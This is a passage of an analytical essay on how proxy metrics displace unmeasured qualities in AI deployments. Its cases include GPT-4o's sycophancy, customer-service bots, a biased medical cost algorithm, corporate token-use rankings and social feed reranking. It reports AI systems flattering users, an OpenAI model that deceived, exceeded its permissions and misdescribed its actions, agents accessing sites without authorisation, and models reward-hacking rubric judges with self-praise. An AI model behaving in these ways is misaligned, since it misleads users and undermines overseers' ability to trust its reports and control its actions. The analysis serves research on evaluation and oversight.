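Other things often change when AI is introduced, as they may have at the Polish centres, and the comparison group can change too. Of the 806 Cursor projects, 382 showed signs of other AI coding tools, and the projects without Cursor may also have used them. The study therefore compares Cursor with ordinary programming in 2024 and 2025, which already involved a lot of AI. On Twitter, the algorithm had influenced whom people followed and what they posted for years before the audit. It had therefore partly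 shaped the latest tweets that the audit used for comparison, so the audit may have underestimated its effect.

Missing records are harder to deal with, because researchers can correct only for differences that someone recorded. The software company's subcontractors did not consistently record the quality of their agents' work, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had figures on speed for all agents but on resolved issues for only some. The Polish study lacked inspection times from before the AI was introduced, which would have helped to distinguish loss of skill from hurry.

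Researchers can sometimes go back and measure a quality that nobody thought to count at the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could study customers' politeness only because the company had kept the text of 3 million chats, including some from before the AI assistant was introduced. Keeping these records costs money and raises privacy questions. But a deployer that kept only monthly totals from before its rollout can't go back and check a quality that someone later starts to worry about.

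## Deployments that were withdrawn or corrected

Outsiders rarely get to study a company's records in this way. But a company that withdraws or corrects an AI system often has to explain why, and its explanation can reveal how a decision came to depend on a number and who noticed what the number left out. A few such cases can't show how often this happens.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated its personality every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users liked it. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

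Adding this signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user feedback scores them at 0.4 and 0.8. If feedback makes up a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.64 to 0.56. Raising feedback's share to two fifths makes the flattering answer win by 0.62 to 0.58, although the main signal's scores have not changed.

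*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers built many candidates and tested the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then did what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April 2025.

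The test results had looked good partly because none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The trial with users recorded thumbs-ups, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval, so the trial was likely to miss the same fault as the training.

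Accounts differ on how much the company knew. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, some staff had noticed something wrong before the release, but they had only an impression, and the numbers were favourable.

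Users complained immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This change may not be enough, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a sycophantic model. In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

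This is a clear case of displacement. Users' approval helped steer both the training and the choice of version. Approval rose in the trial, and candour fell. Weak technology is a poor explanation for the decline in candour, because an earlier version of the same model flattered people less. But OpenAI did not give sycophancy rates for the two versions in either account, and it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the thumbs-up signal.

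The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored the version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. It knowingly accepted some sycophancy to keep improvements it could measure. GPT-5, which was less flattering, became the default only in August.

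Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably wasn't involved in most of these cases. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, so the count doesn't show how many crises ChatGPT caused. But a link is plausible because the chatbot had encouraged some of these people's delusions.

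Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But OpenAI kept trying to increase return visits, one of the measures that had favoured HH. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This gave staff a reason to make later models more flattering, though it doesn't show that they did.

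### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI support assistant in early 2024. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company reported that customers resolved their queries in under two minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as they were with human agents. It also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year.

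Klarna was therefore measuring more than speed and cost. A fall in repeat inquiries is good evidence that problems stayed solved, unless customers had given up. The comparison of times is less convincing, because the assistant may have been answering the easier questions. Suppose two thirds of questions take two minutes whoever answers them, and the rest take 29. An assistant that took only the two-minute questions would appear to cut the average from 11 minutes to two, even though it answered no faster than a person would.

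In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He did not make clear how much of the decline he attributed to Klarna's AI assistant, and the company had also outsourced more of its work while it was cutting costs. The interview nonetheless became a popular example of a company regretting AI. Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to be able to reach a person, and Klarna was running a pilot with two new recruits, in which agents would work remotely and choose when to log in. These agents were eventually meant to replace the few thousand outsourced human agents, not the assistant.

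Siemiatkowski also expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance support agents. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month. March (2025) concluded in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that the company was not retreating from AI. In November 2025, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it started.

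Siemiatkowski had little obvious reason to invent a decline in quality, so his admission deserves some weight. But he gave no figures, and satisfaction and repeat inquiries had both looked fine in 2024. The case is best described as a cost-cutting decision that the company later thought had gone too far. It resembles the restaurant agent that Cross and colleagues describe, which has accurate figures for customer satisfaction but gives them too little weight. It also resembles the doorman story, except that Klarna kept the automation and hired a few people to work alongside it.

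In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

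Even the bank's figure looks too small to justify the cuts. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per working day, a light load unless the calls were unusually long. If the union was right that calls were increasing, the bot had not reduced the workload. The bank would then have gained nothing measurable in exchange for worse service, so the case would not meet the second condition for displacement. It looks more like a cost-cutting decision based on a bad forecast, perhaps because managers overestimated the bot.

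### Predicted cost in place of medical need

Bank staff could see that the phones were still ringing, but people often can't tell when a proxy has harmed them. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and easier access to appointments. For years, many of them used a commercial algorithm to help choose patients by predicting how much each one's care would cost. Cost was a convenient proxy for medical need because sicker patients usually cost more and insurers already had the bills.

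In a 2019 paper in Science, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' records at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly owing to worse access to care.

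The researchers then trained new algorithms on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the algorithm's developer on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

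This is stronger evidence about cause than OpenAI or Klarna has provided, because the researchers measured the neglected quality and then changed only what the algorithm was trained to predict. It also rules out weak technology as the explanation, since an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked Black patients too low.

Using cost to choose patients is a less obvious example of Goodhart's law, because cost had always understated the needs of people who got less care, even before hospitals used it this way. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants, the closest is regressional failure, in which choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Here, choosing the costliest patients selected for easy access to a doctor as well as for sickness. These programmes are also partly meant to save money by keeping people out of hospital, so cost was not purely a proxy, and an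 insurer that cared only about its bills might have been satisfied with the original target.

Soon after the paper appeared, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the developer's owner, asking it to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that the algorithm was not biased. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Neither step shows how many hospitals changed the algorithm's target.

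### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that did better at its tasks but behaved worse. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But it did poorly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. It also sometimes failed to describe its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026).

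On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its latest model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

The model's persistence may explain both its strength and its fault. An agent that keeps trying after the system denies it access will finish more tasks, but it will also break more rules. If OpenAI rewarded the model for finishing tasks, that training could have made it less restrained, much as the thumbs-up signal made GPT-4o less candid. Testing this explanation would require comparing versions of the model with more and less of that training.

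Whatever happened in training, OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of a quality that capability scores don't measure. This is evidence against the view that deployers always follow capability scores. It is weaker evidence that they protect qualities nobody measures, because OpenAI had alignment tests with a pass mark. In 2025, when its staff had only a feeling that something was off, the company released HH. The contrast suggests that a quality is more likely to be protected once someone can test for it. But such tests create a new risk, because developers can train models to pass them, as with any other test.

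OpenAI had other reasons to be careful in 2026. It says that after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds. It paused training of its most advanced models again the week before the Astra announcement, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI also had less to lose by holding the model back, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

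Jackson thinks the decision was probably right but should not be left to a private company. A company that was short of money, or whose rival had just released something better, might have gone ahead despite the same test results, and outsiders would have had trouble finding out. In this case there is some later outside evidence. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's private scenarios. But Gray Swan lists no rate for the shelved model, so its figures don't show how much OpenAI improved between the two.

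### Which failures become public

Journalists write about deployments that are withdrawn or corrected, but seldom about a chatbot that works as planned or one that serves people slightly worse every day without anyone complaining. Suppose ten failed deployments make the news in a year. If journalists hear about one failure in ten, there were 100 failures. If they hear about one in a hundred, there were 1,000. We couldn't work out from the ten stories which was true, or how many deployments succeeded.

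The failures that become public are also easier to notice and fix than most. Users could spot HH's flattery in a single conversation, and OpenAI could restore an older version in about a day. Commonwealth Bank's staff could turn to a union and a tribunal. The patients whom the cost algorithm passed over had no way of knowing, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they could compare the algorithm's scores with medical records. The March version of GPT-4o may be more typical of the failures that go unreported. It was also sycophantic, but it did not cause the same outcry, and OpenAI brought it back to replace HH.

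Successes are just as easy to miss. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, a software company's support agents became faster without annoying customers. That would probably not have made the news, and we know about it because the company shared its records with economists. Companies do announce some successes, as Klarna did in 2024, but they choose which figures to publish and when. Klarna was hoping to sell shares to the public when Siemiatkowski gave his interview in 2025, so it was also addressing investors, both in the 2024 announcement and in his later admission.

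A reversal counts slightly in a company's favour, since it shows that somebody noticed the problem and had the power to act. Companies that never reverse a deployment may have nothing to correct, or may not be looking for problems. To find out how common each case is, researchers would have to choose deployments before knowing how they turned out. They could take every bank that introduced a voice bot in a given year and ring a sample of each bank's callers a week after they called.

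## AI-use targets inside companies and surveys of staff

In 2026, some employers began to measure how much AI their staff used and treated heavy use as a sign of good work. They usually counted tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill by. A token is about three quarters of a word. People called the effort to use as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing".

### Why employers counted tokens

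Terkowitz (2026) explains the appeal in a memo to Amazon's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The company would rather judge people by long-term outcomes, but these can be "time delayed, difficult to measure, and hard to isolate from other trends". Suppose a team finishes a new payment page three weeks early. AI may have saved the time, or the job may have been easier than expected. Any faults in the page may not appear for months. The token count is available the same day because the supplier needs it for billing.

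Measuring AI use is a reasonable way to find out whether people have started using a tool at all, but some executives have treated it as more than that. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He did not explain why half a salary was the right amount, and Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. That may be true, but a colleague who spends as much will not necessarily achieve as much. A manager who sincerely believes otherwise is not gaming the measure but mistaking it for the thing it is meant to track, which is called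 surrogation.

### The rankings at Meta and Amazon

Meta told its staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. One employee then built a ranking called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, which listed the 250 heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Munis estimates that this person's usage could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees had left AI agents working for hours to raise their totals.

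The ranking closed in April, two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. A notice on the page gave the leak of the ranking's data as the reason, and Meta said the employee had taken the ranking down without being asked. Meta also had an official dashboard of engineers' token use. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the company had decided tokens were a bad measure.

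Accounts differ on whether the numbers affected anyone's career. Meta's performance system tracked several hundred measures, including token use, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. In September, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, reports that a spokesperson called this a clarification and said Meta had always judged people by their contributions, but that some employees disagreed. Both sides could be sincere, because a system can track a number that reviewers aren't supposed to use, and employees can't know whether any reviewer uses it. By September, AI agents were helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, so there was little adoption left to encourage. Even so, Pearl (2026), in *Meta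 Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, notes that Meta was urging staff to try its own new agent platform at about the same time.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An internal ranking, Kirorank, scored staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees raised their rank by giving agents unnecessary tasks, and Amazon had to pay for the computing. The company closed Kirorank in May. A senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

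Amazon described Kirorank as a test version that it had never formally approved. It had also told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several worried that managers were watching it anyway. That worry was enough to put pressure on them to raise their scores, since running a pointless agent did them no harm and a low score might have lost them a promotion. Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate, although it requires someone to judge which code is useful.

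In both companies, people gamed token use, which was a proxy for AI adoption. The agents did the pointless work they were given and were not themselves trying to maximise tokens. People would have gamed a ranking based on pages printed in the same way. These cases are therefore evidence about management, and almost no evidence about whether AI systems themselves optimise their scores at the expense of what the scores don't measure. AI did make the gaming unusually easy, because an agent can use up tokens all night unattended.

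### A monthly quota of queries

Staff at a Chinese medical device company had to game their AI-use target themselves. Gong, Li and Pu describe the company, which has nearly 9,000 employees, under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. It had built an AI assistant that could, for example, produce a market research report in minutes, but hardly anyone used it. In March 2025, the chief executive's office ordered everyone outside the production line to make at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who made fewer than 180 would get a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan if it happened again.

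Many employees made exactly 200 queries, and use surged in the last days of each month. After staff complained about the time this took, the company halved the quota in July. Many employees then made exactly 100 queries, the month-end rush eased, and a larger share of the queries concerned real work.

The share of queries that are useful can rise while their number falls. If 30% of 200 queries were useful before the change and 50% of 100 were useful after it, the number of useful queries would have dropped from 60 to 50. Employees would have wasted less time, but the company would also have got slightly less out of the assistant.

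Among the sales staff, people who made more queries in total tended to sell less, while those who made more work-related queries tended to do better. Gong and colleagues conclude that pointless queries took time away from selling. If so, this is displacement, because the quota increased the number of queries but hindered the work it was supposed to help. But people who were already selling little may have had more time to fill their quota, and good salespeople may ask better questions. The company could have found out whether the quota reduced sales by halving it for some sales teams a few months before the others and comparing their sales.

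### Rising bills

By the summer, employers were losing enthusiasm for heavy AI use. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, describes companies whose AI costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In her typical case, a company spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers would face a bill of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. According to 卜's *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*, Meta told about 6,000 employees in June that it would cap their token use, and expected its internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026. Uber and ServiceNow had used up their annual budgets for Anthropic's tools within a few months.

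The Associated Press report gives no productivity figures, and two of the critics it quotes, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, sell AI products themselves. It is still good evidence that companies changed their minds and that money was the main reason. They noticed the waste quickly because every wasted token appeared on a bill. A decline in code quality would not appear there, so how quickly they changed course does not show how soon they would notice worse code.

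### Amazon's defence of flawed metrics

Amazon continued to count AI use. In the October memo, Terkowitz calls token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. But he also writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and he expects this to continue for some time. His reasons are that the teams that have embraced AI most, which Amazon calls frontier teams, are getting more done, and that those that have not are falling behind.

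The memo therefore tells managers to use the figures to decide which teams to examine. They should find out why teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption are not using it effectively, and check that teams around the 90th are delivering correspondingly more. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools should document why. Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Managers also need first-hand experience of AI. According to 新浪网's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the memo, they should be able to describe one task where AI helped them and another where it didn't.

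A measure can be informative even when some people game it, and this is the strongest reply to people who think that quoting Goodhart's law settles the matter. Amazon knew that some of its staff had gamed a measure of AI use, and still found such measures informative. Suppose 90 engineers use between 1 and 10 million tokens a day, and those who use more get more done, while another ten use 20 million each on nothing useful. A manager can still find the engineers who make little use of AI at the bottom of the ranking, but the top ten are all wasting money. The manager can learn something by talking to people at both ends, but would pay the wrong people if they used the ranking to award bonuses.

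The advice to check the heaviest users suits this data, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work on heavy-tailed errors suggests that extreme scores can be the least trustworthy. Meta's top user had a total 400 times the average, which may reflect a hundred productive agents or one left running by mistake.

The claim of a good correlation is harder to assess, because the memo contains no figures and does not define "the outputs that matter". If they include the number of code changes, a correlation is almost guaranteed, since agents use tokens to write code. Amazon's publicity for frontier teams raises the same doubt. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026) describes six Amazon engineers who took 76 days to complete a project planned for 30 developers over 12 to 18 months, which is impressive even if the plan was far too cautious. But the article also cites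 as a success that the team released more code in five months than in the previous ten years, although Terkowitz himself warns against measuring lines of code.

Good teams may also use more AI without that being the reason they are good. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026) describes a pilot with 50 Amazon teams in which the stronger gains came with deliberate changes to how teams worked. If those changes produced most of the benefit, a team that only doubled its token use would gain little.

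Amazon could test its claim with data it probably already has. It would need to follow the same teams over time and choose outcomes that don't depend on the volume of code, such as faults that customers report or releases that engineers have to reverse. It could then compare the correlation between AI use and those outcomes before Kirorank, while it was running and after it closed. If the correlation weakened during the ranking and then recovered, Goodhart's law applied and closing the ranking helped. If the correlation held throughout, the gaming was probably too rare to matter. Better still, Amazon could run an experiment, choosing at random which managers see the figures on AI use and comparing the two groups' teams after six months.

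It would have to repeat the comparison, because the memo may change how people behave. Engineers now know that managers will look at both ends of the range, so the middle is safest. Employees at MedTech Corp worked out which number was safe and stopped when they reached it.

### What staff and customers report

Token counts don't measure the quality of the work, so it makes sense to ask the people who receive it. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, interviewed Amazon employees in March, including a developer who said that her job was now mostly fixing what AI had broken. A product manager told Big Technology that a written document at Amazon "is basically just a box to check now". Huynh (2026), in *On the Death of Amazon’s Writing Culture*, gives a reason. Amazon has long made people write six-page memos before important meetings, partly because nobody could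 write a good one without thinking the problem through, but with AI they now can. Huynh, who worked there for almost 20 years, repeats a story about a senior manager who was evidently reading his own memo for the first time while presenting it.

If this is common, memos have lost their value as a sign of thought, much as polished prose did in the scientific papers that Kusumegi and colleagues studied. But people with complaints are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, and Huynh heard his story second-hand. A survey can at least show how many people share the complaint.

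In September 2025, BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published the best-known of these surveys in Harvard Business Review. They gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that it made up about 15% of the material they received at work, and that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. About half thought less of the sender's ability.

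The researchers used these estimates and people's salaries to put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The estimates depend on respondents' judgement of whether a colleague had used AI, whether the result was bad enough to count and how long it had held them up. The total may well include bad reports written without AI, and respondents may have missed good AI-assisted work because they had no reason to suspect it. BetterUp also had a commercial interest in finding a problem that better coaching would prevent.

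The larger problem is that the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. Offices produced many empty documents before 2022, and if 40% of employees had received one every month then, AI would have changed only how they were written. The survey shows that many people feel AI has given them extra work, but it can't show that the average quality of what they receive has fallen.

The workslop survey also counts only the time lost to AI, not the time saved. A survey published in January 2026 by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, covered both. Most of the roughly 3,200 employees and managers surveyed said that AI saved them time, but nearly 40% of the time saved went on correcting and rewriting what it produced. At that rate, someone who saves five hours a week spends two of them on corrections and still gains three. These figures are also estimates, and in METR's first trial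 developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. A person's own estimate may also leave out the hours that colleagues spend repairing the work, which the workslop survey was meant to measure.

Surveys of customers tend to be larger but have similar gaps. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. People can hold that preference without ever having had bad service from a chatbot. In 2025, Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customers' opinions, asked more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries about their experience with AI. Nearly one in five of those who had used it for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general.

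The Qualtrics figure is a good reason to look closely at customer service, but comparing support chatbots with other uses of AI is unfair to the chatbots. People mostly contact customer service when something has already gone wrong, and they use AI for many easier things. If one in five callers also got no help from human agents, the chatbots did no worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study did have scores from before the AI was introduced, and it found that customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

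Employers could make their surveys much more informative at little cost. Before introducing an AI tool, they could ask staff how much of the material they receive is useless, then ask the same people again six months later, along with colleagues who are still waiting for the tool. They could also have staff rate a sample of documents without telling them which ones AI helped to write. Otherwise, their opinions of AI may make them too harsh or too lenient towards documents they suspect it wrote.

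## Trials of broader measures

If displacement comes from what a proxy leaves out, adding the missing quality to the proxy should reduce it. Measuring such qualities used to be expensive. A support desk could count closed tickets for free, but someone had to read the chats to judge whether the answers were clear or kind. Optimists about AI argue that language models have largely removed this obstacle because they can cheaply score every chat for clarity, tone or care. Researchers have tried versions of this idea on social media feeds and in model training, and it worked better on the feeds.

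### Feeds ranked for common ground

Milli and colleagues only simulated their alternative Twitter feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed real feeds for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, Reddit and X had picked for them and altered the selection before it reached the screen. Chance decided whether a participant kept the platform's own ranking or got one of five others:

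- The first moved up posts that an AI classifier scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that defy stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position.
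- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

Averaged over all five new rankings, the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been widening in the United States by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of widening. It shrank partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

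The effect is small and may be partly due to chance, since it was one of ten main outcomes, seven of which showed no significant change. But all five rankings moved the gap in the same direction, and an earlier trial had found a similar effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 people saw on X for ten days. People who saw less felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party.

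The effect on engagement was also small. Participants with the new rankings spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's existing ranking was evidently not getting as much of people's time as a ranking could, since they spent more time there after a change made for other reasons. Like the content feed that starts well inside its resource limit, X therefore had room to promote common ground without reducing viewing time. However, the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. In the shorter trial, people reposted and liked posts at about the same rate, but ScienceBlog reports that those who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on the platform, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

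Another quality got slightly worse. Participants with the new rankings reported a few more bad experiences on the platforms, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or defied stereotypes accounted for most of this, perhaps because they showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The added news did not make participants better informed, either, although that was its purpose. The ranking that moved insults down did best overall, since it reduced polarisation without a significant loss in how people rated their experience. (Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes the classifier, paid part of the cost of testing the two rankings that used it.)

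This partly supports the optimists. An AI judge scored qualities that platforms had not been ranking by, and the result was modestly better with little downside. But the people who wrote the posts didn't know they were being scored for compassion. If X adopted the ranking, writers would have a reason to write whatever the classifier scores as compassionate. Stray and colleagues expect writers to respond by becoming more constructive, which would make the benefit larger than in the trial. Some probably would, but others would learn which phrases score well.

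### Training models on scoring guides

Training fits a model to its score far more thoroughly than any writer could adapt to one. No automatic check can identify a good answer to a medical question, so many developers use a rubric, which lists what an answer to a particular question should contain and gives each item a weight. A second model, the judge, decides which items the answer satisfies, and the score is those items' share of the total weight.

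For example, a guide for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for naming possible causes. An answer that omits only the question about duration scores 7 out of 10. It would score the same if it also contained a dangerous falsehood, because no item covers false statements.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model in this way on medical and science questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) during training, then had a panel of three leading models apply the same guides to the results.

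With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Of the items for which the model had just started to get credit, all three panel members rejected 39% early in the medical training and 65% by the end. The model was increasingly learning to get credit from the judge without meeting the requirements. Typically, a rejected answer met half of a two-part requirement, implied a point without making it, or merely stayed on the right topic. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

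Better judges therefore solve much of this problem, although they cost more to run. They can't add what the guide leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of answers to medical questions, one from before training and one from after training with the strong judge. When the panel members had the guide, they preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

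| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The guides help to explain this pattern, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A guide's writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer might mislead or ramble. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

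This is displacement inside a measure that was supposed to prevent it, and the comparison is fair because it is between the trained model and the same model before training. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once and did not ask doctors which complete answers were better. They had checked the panel of AI judges against human experts only on individual items, where it agreed with them about as well as experts agree with one another. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter originals is more convincing than a preference for the longer answers would have been.

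Models often write the guides as well. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which such a guide omitted something essential, so a poor answer earned full marks. It investigates whether exposing these failures during writing leads to better guides. Bias in the judge is a further problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias includes favouring wordiness, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. If a sentence of self-praise adds 0.1 to the score and a real improvement of the same size takes much more skill, the model will tend to learn the self-praise first. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

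An AI judge therefore seems more trustworthy for sorting work that people have already done than for training a model that can adapt to the judge. The feeds and the medical answers differ in many other ways, so comparing them isn't a clean test, but the contrast fits the theory because ranking thirty existing posts applies far less optimisation pressure than thousands of rounds of training.

### Stopping early and holding something back

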